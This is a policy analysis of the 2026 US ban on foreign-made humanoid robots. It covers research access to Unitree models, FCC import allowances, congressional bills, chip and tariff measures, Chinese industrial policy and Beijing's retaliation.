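The American humanoids with published prices or terms either cost much more than the G1 or aren't available to researchers. The table combines figures from Sacra and Live in the Future.

| Robot | Price | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 (China) | About $13,500 to $16,000 | On sale |
| Sprout (US) | About $50,000 | On sale |
| Phantom (US) | $100,000 a year | Lease, in a version for car assembly and military reconnaissance |
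| Atlas (US) | None | All 2026 production goes to Hyundai and Google DeepMind |

A laboratory with $150,000 could buy ten G1s at $15,000 each or three Sprouts. The difference matters most to groups that try risky movements, because their robots fall over and break. Live in the Future concludes that a university looking for an American equivalent of the G1 can't get one by paying more and will have to wait. That is a little too strong given that Sprout exists, though the university would get far fewer robots for its money.

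The table also shows that the ban affects software developers unevenly. Google DeepMind has a share of this year's Atlas robots and already works with Apptronik's Apollo 2, so it has American robots to run its models on. A university group or young startup usually has neither the money nor the partnerships to get them. Semafor's warning about a shortage of robot bodies, prompted by Google DeepMind's release, therefore applies much less to Google DeepMind than to smaller developers.

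### A Chinese body with an American brain

The ban could interrupt projects such as the H2 Plus, a research humanoid that Nvidia and Unitree announced in June. WIRED's *The Humanoid Robot of the Future Is a 6-Foot-Tall Beefcake* describes a 150-pound Unitree body with Nvidia's Thor T5000 chip, which can run AI models on board. It also has security features that seem meant to reassure users about their data. Nvidia expects the robot to help researchers, including those at American universities, build advanced humanoids and train them with their own algorithms.

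A shared robot design lets one laboratory run another's software on the same hardware and check the results. If Unitree releases a better version next year, laboratories in Europe and China could switch to it while American ones stayed on the old one. The American laboratories could still compare results with each other, but less easily with everyone else.

The ban depends only on the hardware, so the robot's American brain doesn't exempt it. Unitree says the FCC has authorized the H2, but it isn't publicly clear whether that authorization extends to the H2 Plus, which has a different computer and hands. If it doesn't, a laboratory might still be able to buy a standard H2 and add the other parts itself, since the ban doesn't cover parts sold separately.

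Nvidia has less to lose than the researchers. Spencer Huang, who leads its robotics products, told WIRED that the company wants to supply as many humanoid makers as possible and that Unitree was only the first. Nvidia can sell the same computer to Apptronik or a German company, but a laboratory with several years of code for Unitree's robots can't switch so easily.

### What Unitree can and can't sell

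On 31 July, Unitree published an updated prospectus for its share listing. According to *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the company said in the prospectus that all its main products had FCC authorization, including the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and the Go2, B2 and A2 quadrupeds. American laboratories can therefore still buy a G1.

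Unitree warned in its prospectus that the US could bar its next models, and that the FCC might one day withdraw authorization from the current ones. Even if the FCC doesn't, approved models will gradually become outdated, because many hardware changes need a waiver. A group that studies how robots plan a chore may be happy with a G1 for years, but a group that needs stronger motors or better hands could be at a disadvantage as soon as Unitree releases them.

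The research firm IDC estimates in *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) that if the ban lasted until 2030, US sales of humanoids would be 41% below its normal forecast in 2027 and 58% below it in 2030. Even in this scenario, its worst case, IDC assumes that foreign makers will keep improving the hardware of approved robots without new authorizations, which may be harder than IDC expects.

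IDC also expects the category to lose almost 80% of its 2030 revenue. If sales volume fell by 58%, the average humanoid would sell for about half as much as in the normal forecast, so the lost sales in IDC's model must be mostly of expensive robots. This fits IDC's explanation that American builders depend on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets and won't reach mass production until the end of 2028. On this account, the ban hurts American robot makers as well as their customers.

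IDC's other widely repeated figure, more than $6 billion in lost revenue by 2030, covers humanoids, robot vacuums and commercial robots. *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) applies it to humanoids alone, which greatly overstates the expected damage to them.

### Can researchers import new models anyway?

Researchers may have a way around the ban. An FCC rule lets importers bring in up to 4,000 unauthorized devices of one model for testing and evaluation, and the head of the agency's engineering office can approve more. If the rule applies to listed robots, that limit is higher than any laboratory would need.

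The FCC wants to reduce this from 4,000 to 40 for equipment on the Covered List. Its proposal, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), calls 4,000 "an unreasonably large number" and says that 40 seems sufficient, based on the agency's experience of device testing. The commissioners adopted the proposal on 22 July, six days before robots were added to the list, so they probably didn't base the new number on any study of what robotics laboratories need.

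The limit of 4,000 stays in force until the FCC adopts a final rule. Ten trade groups asked for more time to comment, arguing that the proposals would affect much of the economy. On 26 August, the FCC gave them one extra week for replies and refused the rest, saying national security required quick action. The comment period closed on 28 September.

If every importer could bring in 40 robots of each model, most universities would have enough. Even if universities had bought all 1,500 of RoboStore's robots, they would average only ten each. The lower limit would matter more to companies that want a large fleet to collect training data.

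Universities may not be able to use the allowance at all. The present rule covers testing for three purposes: checking compliance with FCC rules, developing a product, and deciding whether a device is suitable for the market. A startup writing software for humanoids could plausibly call its work product development, but a professor who studies how robots keep their balance would have a weaker claim.

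The allowance also may not apply to listed equipment. In 2022, the FCC said that such equipment was not eligible for exemptions from the authorization requirements. In July, it described the allowance as a loophole that companies "could conceivably use". Alden is confident that research institutions can rely on it, but a cautious university lawyer might want written confirmation from the FCC first.

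Two other parts of the proposal could help some researchers:

- People can already import up to three unauthorized devices of certain kinds for personal use. The FCC proposes to define this to include noncommercial use by nonprofit organizations, which might cover many universities. However, it also asks whether to abolish the exemption for listed equipment.
- The FCC would allow imports for developing products under federal contracts, or products meant only for the government. A laboratory working for the Department of War might therefore get a new Chinese humanoid more easily than one with a private grant.

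Even if these routes work, they would be less convenient than buying from a shop. A distributor can't import an unauthorized robot for resale, so each laboratory would probably have to import its own and might have to send it back to China for repair.

### Would a protected market help American companies?

Alden makes the most detailed case that the ban would help American robotics. In Alden's view, an American company can't sensibly invest in a cheap, open humanoid while it has to compete with subsidized Chinese production, lower wages and Shenzhen's dense network of suppliers. The ban removes that competition for new models and gives investors some certainty, which could produce an "American Unitree".

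Several people in the industry expect the ban to encourage domestic production. Robert Little, a robotics adviser, told Manufacturing Dive that it also gives foreign suppliers a reason to build factories in the United States. Gavin Kenneally, chief executive of Ghost Robotics, told WIRED in June that without a serious policy response, the country risked losing the commercial robot market to Unitree as it had lost the drone market to DJI. Ghost Robotics makes legged robots for defense and security, so it competes fairly directly with Unitree.

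Alden says the ban will barely reduce American demand for foreign humanoids, because most of it comes from researchers, who can import new models under the 4,000-unit allowance. But if so, an American equivalent of Unitree would have few protected customers. Alden responds by supporting the limit of 40, which would push larger buyers toward American robots but also cause them the disruption that Alden says critics exaggerate. Because researchers are most of the market, the ban can't fully protect both research and American manufacturers.

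That market is also small. The US accounted for 13.30% of Unitree's revenue in the latest period its prospectus covers. If that share stayed the same in the first nine months of 2026, its US sales were about 240 million yuan, or $36 million. By comparison, Standard Bots, which makes industrial arms, raised $200 million in one funding round in June, Demaitre reports. Investors in an American company like Unitree would have to believe the market will grow a great deal, and a shortage of affordable robots in the meantime could slow that growth.

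Rueben Scriven, a research manager at the market research firm Interact Analysis, thinks it will. He told Demaitre that cheap Chinese humanoids had been educating the American market by appearing in promotions and entertainment. He also said the ban hampers American companies that want to manufacture in China. Andrew Kang, who runs the robot investment company RoboStrategy, told Semafor that the new limits are "almost impossible to solve for in the short term".

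Georg Stieler, the adviser who worried about startups, cited drones as a warning. After years of restrictions on DJI, he said, the US still had no competitive maker of mass-market consumer drones, and the American company Skydio had left that market in 2023. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the ban's supporters, because ordinary Americans could still buy new DJI models until the FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, so Skydio never had the kind of protection that robot makers have now. But Stieler is right that keeping competitors out doesn't by itself create suppliers of motors and gears.

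Some supporters of the ban say it isn't enough by itself. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, called it a "sensible first step" but said that "protection and leadership are different things", according to Koetsier. *GrayMatter Robotics CEO* (Kabir, 2026), a commentary for Fortune, also backs the ban but argues that protection alone won't win the race. Samuel Reeves of FORT Robotics objects that the ban is too broad because it also shuts out allies whose robots could fill some of the gap.

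Nearly everyone on both sides agrees that American companies can't yet make cheap humanoids from mostly American parts. They disagree about whether the companies will learn to do so before the shortage does much harm. A lot depends on the Department of War. Alden wants it to approve robots that companies assemble in the US with parts from allies, provided the companies have a credible plan to replace those parts with American ones. Such approvals would help considerably, but the department had announced none for ground robots by early December.

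### What has changed since July?

The clearest change is that RoboStore launched Robo Inc. on 10 August, less than two weeks after the ban, to make robots in the United States. The new company has a 66,000-square-foot site on Long Island, which it expects to open fully by the first fiscal quarter of 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *RoboStore plans US humanoid robot production for 2027*. The company's first projects include a wheeled robot for healthcare and a separate machine for universities and research organizations.

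The ban's supporters hoped for this kind of response. The preparations presumably began earlier, though, because a company can't plan a factory in 13 days. Robo Inc. still has to show that it can make the robots, and assembling them on Long Island won't be enough if most of the value of their parts comes from abroad. The change could even make approved Unitree robots harder to find, since Humanoid.guide describes RoboStore as a former distributor, although other resellers remain.

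The largest American plan to produce humanoids for homes predates the ban. 1X opened a factory in California and planned to ship 10,000 of its NEO humanoids within twelve months, according to Buy American Campaign's *America’s First Humanoid Robot Factory Just Opened in California*. Shipping that many would greatly increase the still-small supply of American-made humanoids.

Nobody has published figures on whether American buyers have paid more for humanoids since July. The robot-software company OpenMind forecast that prices could triple, with a $50,000 robot rising to $150,000. That is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate for a robot with no Chinese parts, though the law doesn't require removing all of them. In 2025, a Unitree executive said that 145% tariffs would also raise the American price of a G1, from $16,000 to roughly $40,000, Fortune reported.

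There is no good evidence yet that research has moved abroad, as Kyle Chan feared it would. IDC expects Chinese makers to send more robots to Europe, particularly the UK, France, Germany and Eastern Europe, but that is a forecast about sales rather than research. A laboratory would also have little reason to move while it can still buy a G1 at home. If the ban does drive research away, new groups will probably start abroad before existing ones move, which is hard to measure.

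### Unitree after the ban

Unitree went ahead with its Shanghai listing and found investors easily. It offered about 40.4 million shares, a tenth of the company, at 150.80 yuan each, for a total of roughly 6.1 billion yuan ($915 million). Trading began on 19 August. According to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026), the price peaked at 1,100 yuan and stood at 666 yuan on 29 October. At that price, the company was still worth about $40 billion.

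Investors were evidently not very worried about the American market, and Unitree's accounts suggest why. TechNode's *Unitree’s first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026) gives revenue for July to September, the quarter when the ban began, as 665 million yuan. The figures in Zhang's *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%* (2026) imply year-on-year growth of about 49% in the first half of the year, so growth sped up to nearly 70% in that quarter. At its average growth rate for the first nine months of the year, Unitree could replace all its American revenue with about four months of growth elsewhere.

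Unitree's profit for the quarter fell by 17%, but the ban doesn't seem to be the reason. The company spent 127 million yuan on research and development, three and a half times as much as a year earlier, and said that much of the increase went on AI models for robots and the computing to train them. Unitree may lose some hardware customers because of the ban while it is investing heavily in software.

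The quarterly reports don't show what has happened to Unitree's sales in the United States. The American share of revenue had fallen before the ban, from 19.54% to 13.30% between the last two periods in the prospectus. Even so, American spending would have risen if total revenue grew by more than 47%. Sales could have gone up since July if laboratories stocked up on approved models. Unitree's annual report for 2026, due by the end of April, may give the first figure for American revenue that includes several months of the ban.

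## What else are Washington and Beijing doing about robots?

The FCC's ban and most of Washington's other robot measures apply to finished robots. Beijing has done more about parts and software. The table sorts the main measures by the part of the robot they affect. Several are only proposals.

| Part of the robot | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Proposed screening of foreign investment in humanoid technology | Training centers, proposed export controls on AI |
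| Chips | Export controls on powerful data center chips | Support for chip development in Beijing |
| Components | An investigation that could lead to tariffs | Export licenses for rare earths and magnets, support for component makers in Shanghai |
| Finished robots | The FCC's ban, bills against government purchases | Subsidies, state purchases |

### The defense bill

On 22 July, six days before the ban, the House of Representatives passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The vote was 216 to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). Section 163 would stop the Department of War from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to "foreign adversaries". That group includes China, Russia and Iran, according to Richard Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech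 rivalry intensifies* (2026).

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb thinks the practical effect may be limited, because other rules already restrict what the department can buy. The section also leaves out four-legged robots, even though both Unitree flaws the government cited in July affected the company's robot dogs.

But section 163 seems to go further than the FCC's rule in one respect. Its title, as listed by Bill Sponsor, covers humanoids "produced, developed, or controlled" by adversaries. If Unitree built a humanoid in Texas from mostly American parts, it would pass the FCC's origin test, but the military probably still couldn't buy it.

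Much of section 163 comes from the GUARD Act, introduced in the summer of 2025 by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The full act would also have required officials to consider adding Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds to the Covered List. The House left that part out, and on 23 July Richard Chen wrote that the bill didn't affect commercial sales. But five days later, the FCC added robots from every country to the list.

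The executive branch had moved faster than its allies in Congress were asking. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Moolenaar, 2025), a proposed change to the previous year's defense bill, would have given a national security agency a year to decide whether Unitree's equipment posed an unacceptable risk.

The defense bill was not yet law in early December. On 14 July, a motion to take up the Senate's version got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats blocked it over the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

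By 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was preparing to combine the defense bill with a stopgap spending measure, because government funding runs out on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune thought the defense bill could pass if it were combined with another bill. The disputes it describes are about Iran and military spending, so disagreement over robots is unlikely to delay the bill. Section 163 will have no force, however, unless it remains in the final text.

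### Other bills on government purchases

Federal agencies can still buy foreign robots under the FCC's ban, and several members of Congress want to close that gap. The broadest bill is the American Security Robotics Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced on 26 March. It would bar agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies tied to adversary nations, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*.

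FDD (2026), the think tank whose Craig Singleton praised the FCC's ban, says the bill would also stop anyone from spending federal funds on such robots. This could affect a local police department that buys robots with a federal grant. The bill exempts counterterrorism and counterintelligence work if the robot is modified so that it can't send data to its manufacturer. The bill's sponsors evidently think this change makes some Chinese robots safe enough to use, a possibility the FCC's rule doesn't allow for.

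Republican senator Bill Cassidy's Humanoid ROBOT Act would apply to federal contractors as well as agencies. According to PolicyRisk's *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025*, its ban would begin 180 days after the bill became law, and the Department of War could waive it for research or national security. The bill had not advanced past introduction by May 2026.

Cassidy's bill would also expand the government's screening of foreign investment in humanoid technology. That could matter if a Chinese company tried to get around the FCC's ban by opening an American factory or buying an American robot maker.

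Under the U.S. congressional bill, a humanoid must look roughly human, use AI, perform human tasks and understand spoken or written commands. A robot sold with only the software for walking and balancing might not qualify, even though its owner could add a language model later.

House members also offered robot amendments to this year's defense bill. Biggs (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Department of War stop buying a wider class of robots within a year. Another amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have applied to every executive agency. It defines a ground robot as a device "capable of locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground" that operates at a distance from its supervisors, in response to commands or sensor data. The FCC's definition in July was nearly identical, so its drafters probably drew on language already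 circulating in Congress.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then control the House, but that probably won't end the effort, since Schumer leads the party in the Senate.

### Chips and tariffs

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. These controls make it harder to train robot software in China, but they mostly don't affect the computers inside robots.

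Developers train a large model on hundreds of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips need fast memory and fast connections to each other. A robot can run the finished model on one small computer. MERICS explains that Nvidia's Jetson modules have plenty of computing power, but their memory is relatively slow and they can't connect to other chips. Unitree can therefore put an American computer in a humanoid even if it can't buy the best American chips to train the humanoid's VLA.

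So far the chip controls look manageable for robot models, which are small compared with chatbot models. The Beijing Academy, for example, trained RoboBrain 2.5 on Chinese chips. The controls would hinder larger models more.

Washington could extend the controls to Jetson modules, as MERICS warned, which would hurt Chinese robot makers more directly. But Nvidia would lose customers, and Chinese chip companies would have a protected market for robot computers. It would also hurt American researchers who use the H2 Plus, which depends on a Jetson module.

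In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. If it finds that they do, the president can impose tariffs on them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act.

A tariff would raise the cost of parts that the FCC's ban doesn't cover. If a company in Texas built a humanoid with $40,000 of imported parts, a 25% tariff would add $10,000 to its costs. The company would have a stronger reason to buy American parts, but many of those aren't yet made in the quantities it would need.

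### China's plans and funds

The Chinese government classes robots as "embodied AI", meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world, a category that also includes self-driving cars and drones. The government named embodied AI a priority in its annual work report in March 2025, and the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 lists it among the main new industries. China also aims to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker by 2030.

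*Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, traces this to Xi Jinping's belief that AI should serve the "real economy" of goods and essential services. It also cites China's aging population and the army's interest in robots. The official military newspaper has described hypothetical robots that adjust their own plans in battle, which would make them harder to stop by jamming their communications.

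Beijing could also gain influence abroad. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer write that if China became the main supplier of robots, other countries might come to depend on it even more than they did for 5G networks or solar panels. This is their analysis, not a stated Chinese plan, but the American officials behind the ban fear something very similar.

Three sets of funds give an idea of the money involved:

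| Fund | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| National venture capital fund and three regional funds | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Robotics and other emerging technologies |
| Beijing city fund | 100 billion yuan over 15 years | AI and robotics |
| Shanghai fund | 560 million yuan at first closing | Embodied AI |

The first figure, about $150 billion, is less impressive as an annual average of 50 billion yuan, which robotics has to share with other technologies. Chinese robotics companies raised nearly twice that average in the first half of 2026 alone, although some of that money may have come from the state.

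Local governments in China tend to support the part of the robot that their own companies already make well. According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, the city of Beijing concentrates on chips because the chip designer Cambricon is based there, while Shanghai concentrates on core components such as sensors. Guangdong, home to UBTech, and Zhejiang, home to Unitree, support complete humanoids. Hubei focuses on smart vehicles.

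### Can subsidies make humanoids worth buying?

Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects, and some offer discounts on humanoids. These subsidies may not be enough to persuade factories to buy humanoids. MERICS cites an estimate by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, that a humanoid has to cost no more than 160,000 yuan. The estimate assumes that the robot replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and that the factory wants its money back within two years.

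An industrial humanoid in China costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. Even with a 30% discount, the cheapest would cost 210,000 yuan. If the robot worked at half the speed of a person, as UBTech's founder says humanoids do, it would save only 40,000 yuan a year, and the break-even price would fall to 80,000 yuan. Longer hours would help, since a robot working two shifts at half speed could do one person's work.

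State-owned companies can still buy humanoids that wouldn't pay for themselves, so public money could end up supporting too many similar manufacturers. In November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, counted around 150 companies making humanoids. One of its representatives has acknowledged that such a crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. MERICS thinks a new government committee on technical standards might force some of the companies out.

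Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer compare this with electric cars. Provinces competed to support their own carmakers, which wasted a lot of money but also helped produce the world's leading electric car industry. The same could happen with robots, though many local governments now have heavy debts and may not be able to afford it again.

Beijing also has to consider jobs. MERICS cites some estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, and says nearly 300 million migrant workers have little protection if they lose theirs. Beijing has given this risk more attention in recent policy documents, but MERICS expects it to continue with automation anyway.

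### What China could withhold

China's strongest leverage over American robot makers is its control of magnets. In April 2025, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong when hot, which is important in humanoids because their motors easily overheat.

The Next Web's *China threatens 'resolute' retaliation over the US robot ban* (2026) described rare earths as Beijing's leverage. Chinese officials can license exports selectively, approving rare-earth magnets for a carmaker while delaying them for a robot company. But each delay gives other countries a reason to build their own magnet plants, which would weaken Beijing's position over time.

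China may also restrict exports of AI software. On 16 October, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so American laboratories could keep using open models such as LingBot-VLA 2.0. The controls could apply to an unreleased model, especially one inside a robot that a Chinese company ships abroad, because the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas.

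### How did Beijing respond to the ban?

China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" on 29 July, according to The Standard's *China criticises US bans on imports of Chinese robots* (2026). The next day, in a statement carried by Xinhua, the commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the ban immediately. It accused the FCC of ignoring China's repeated complaints and its restraint over earlier restrictions. It said China would "resolutely retaliate" if the United States persisted, as translated in Reuters's *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* (2026).

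The ministry also said the rule only appears non-discriminatory. The criticism is partly fair, since a ban on all foreign humanoids affects China far more than any other country. But a Swiss or South Korean robot maker faces the same legal barrier.

On 5 August, China announced controls on drone exports to the United States and barred dealings with six American entities, Fortune reported. These measures may not have been a response to the robot ban. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites two other American actions as reasons: the FCC's ban on Chinese drones, and the addition of 43 Chinese companies to a list meant to keep out goods made with forced labor.

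Beijing seems to prefer retaliation that resembles the original measure. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later, China restricted 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). In August, it responded to a drone ban by imposing its own drone controls.

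The equivalent for robots would be to restrict exports of the models Americans can still buy. American laboratories would then face a shortage immediately instead of in a few years. Unitree would lose sales, but it doesn't depend heavily on the American market.

When the ban came, Xi Jinping was due to visit Donald Trump in the United States in September, following a friendly meeting in Beijing in May. Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press expected the ban to test relations before the trip. The ban was still in force in early December.

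### Protecting strengths or repairing weaknesses?

The American measures do more to protect the country's strength in software than to fix its weakness in hardware. Chip controls make it more expensive for Chinese companies to train competing models. The FCC's ban may attract investment in hardware, but it doesn't fund factories, and neither would the bills on government purchases. Section 163 would create little new demand for American humanoids if the military was already unlikely to buy Chinese ones.

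China is doing more about its weaknesses. Its training centers address the shortage of robot data, and Beijing's work on chips could eventually reduce the industry's dependence on Nvidia. Shanghai's support for components might help Chinese companies make the precision screws they now buy from Germany and Japan. Guangdong and Zhejiang's support for complete humanoids is harder to justify on these grounds, since China already makes most of the world's humanoids and its planners worry that it has too many manufacturers.

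China's weakness in software may also be easier to fix than America's in magnets, because Chinese developers can download American models such as π0.5, study them and build on them, while American robot makers have no similar shortcut.
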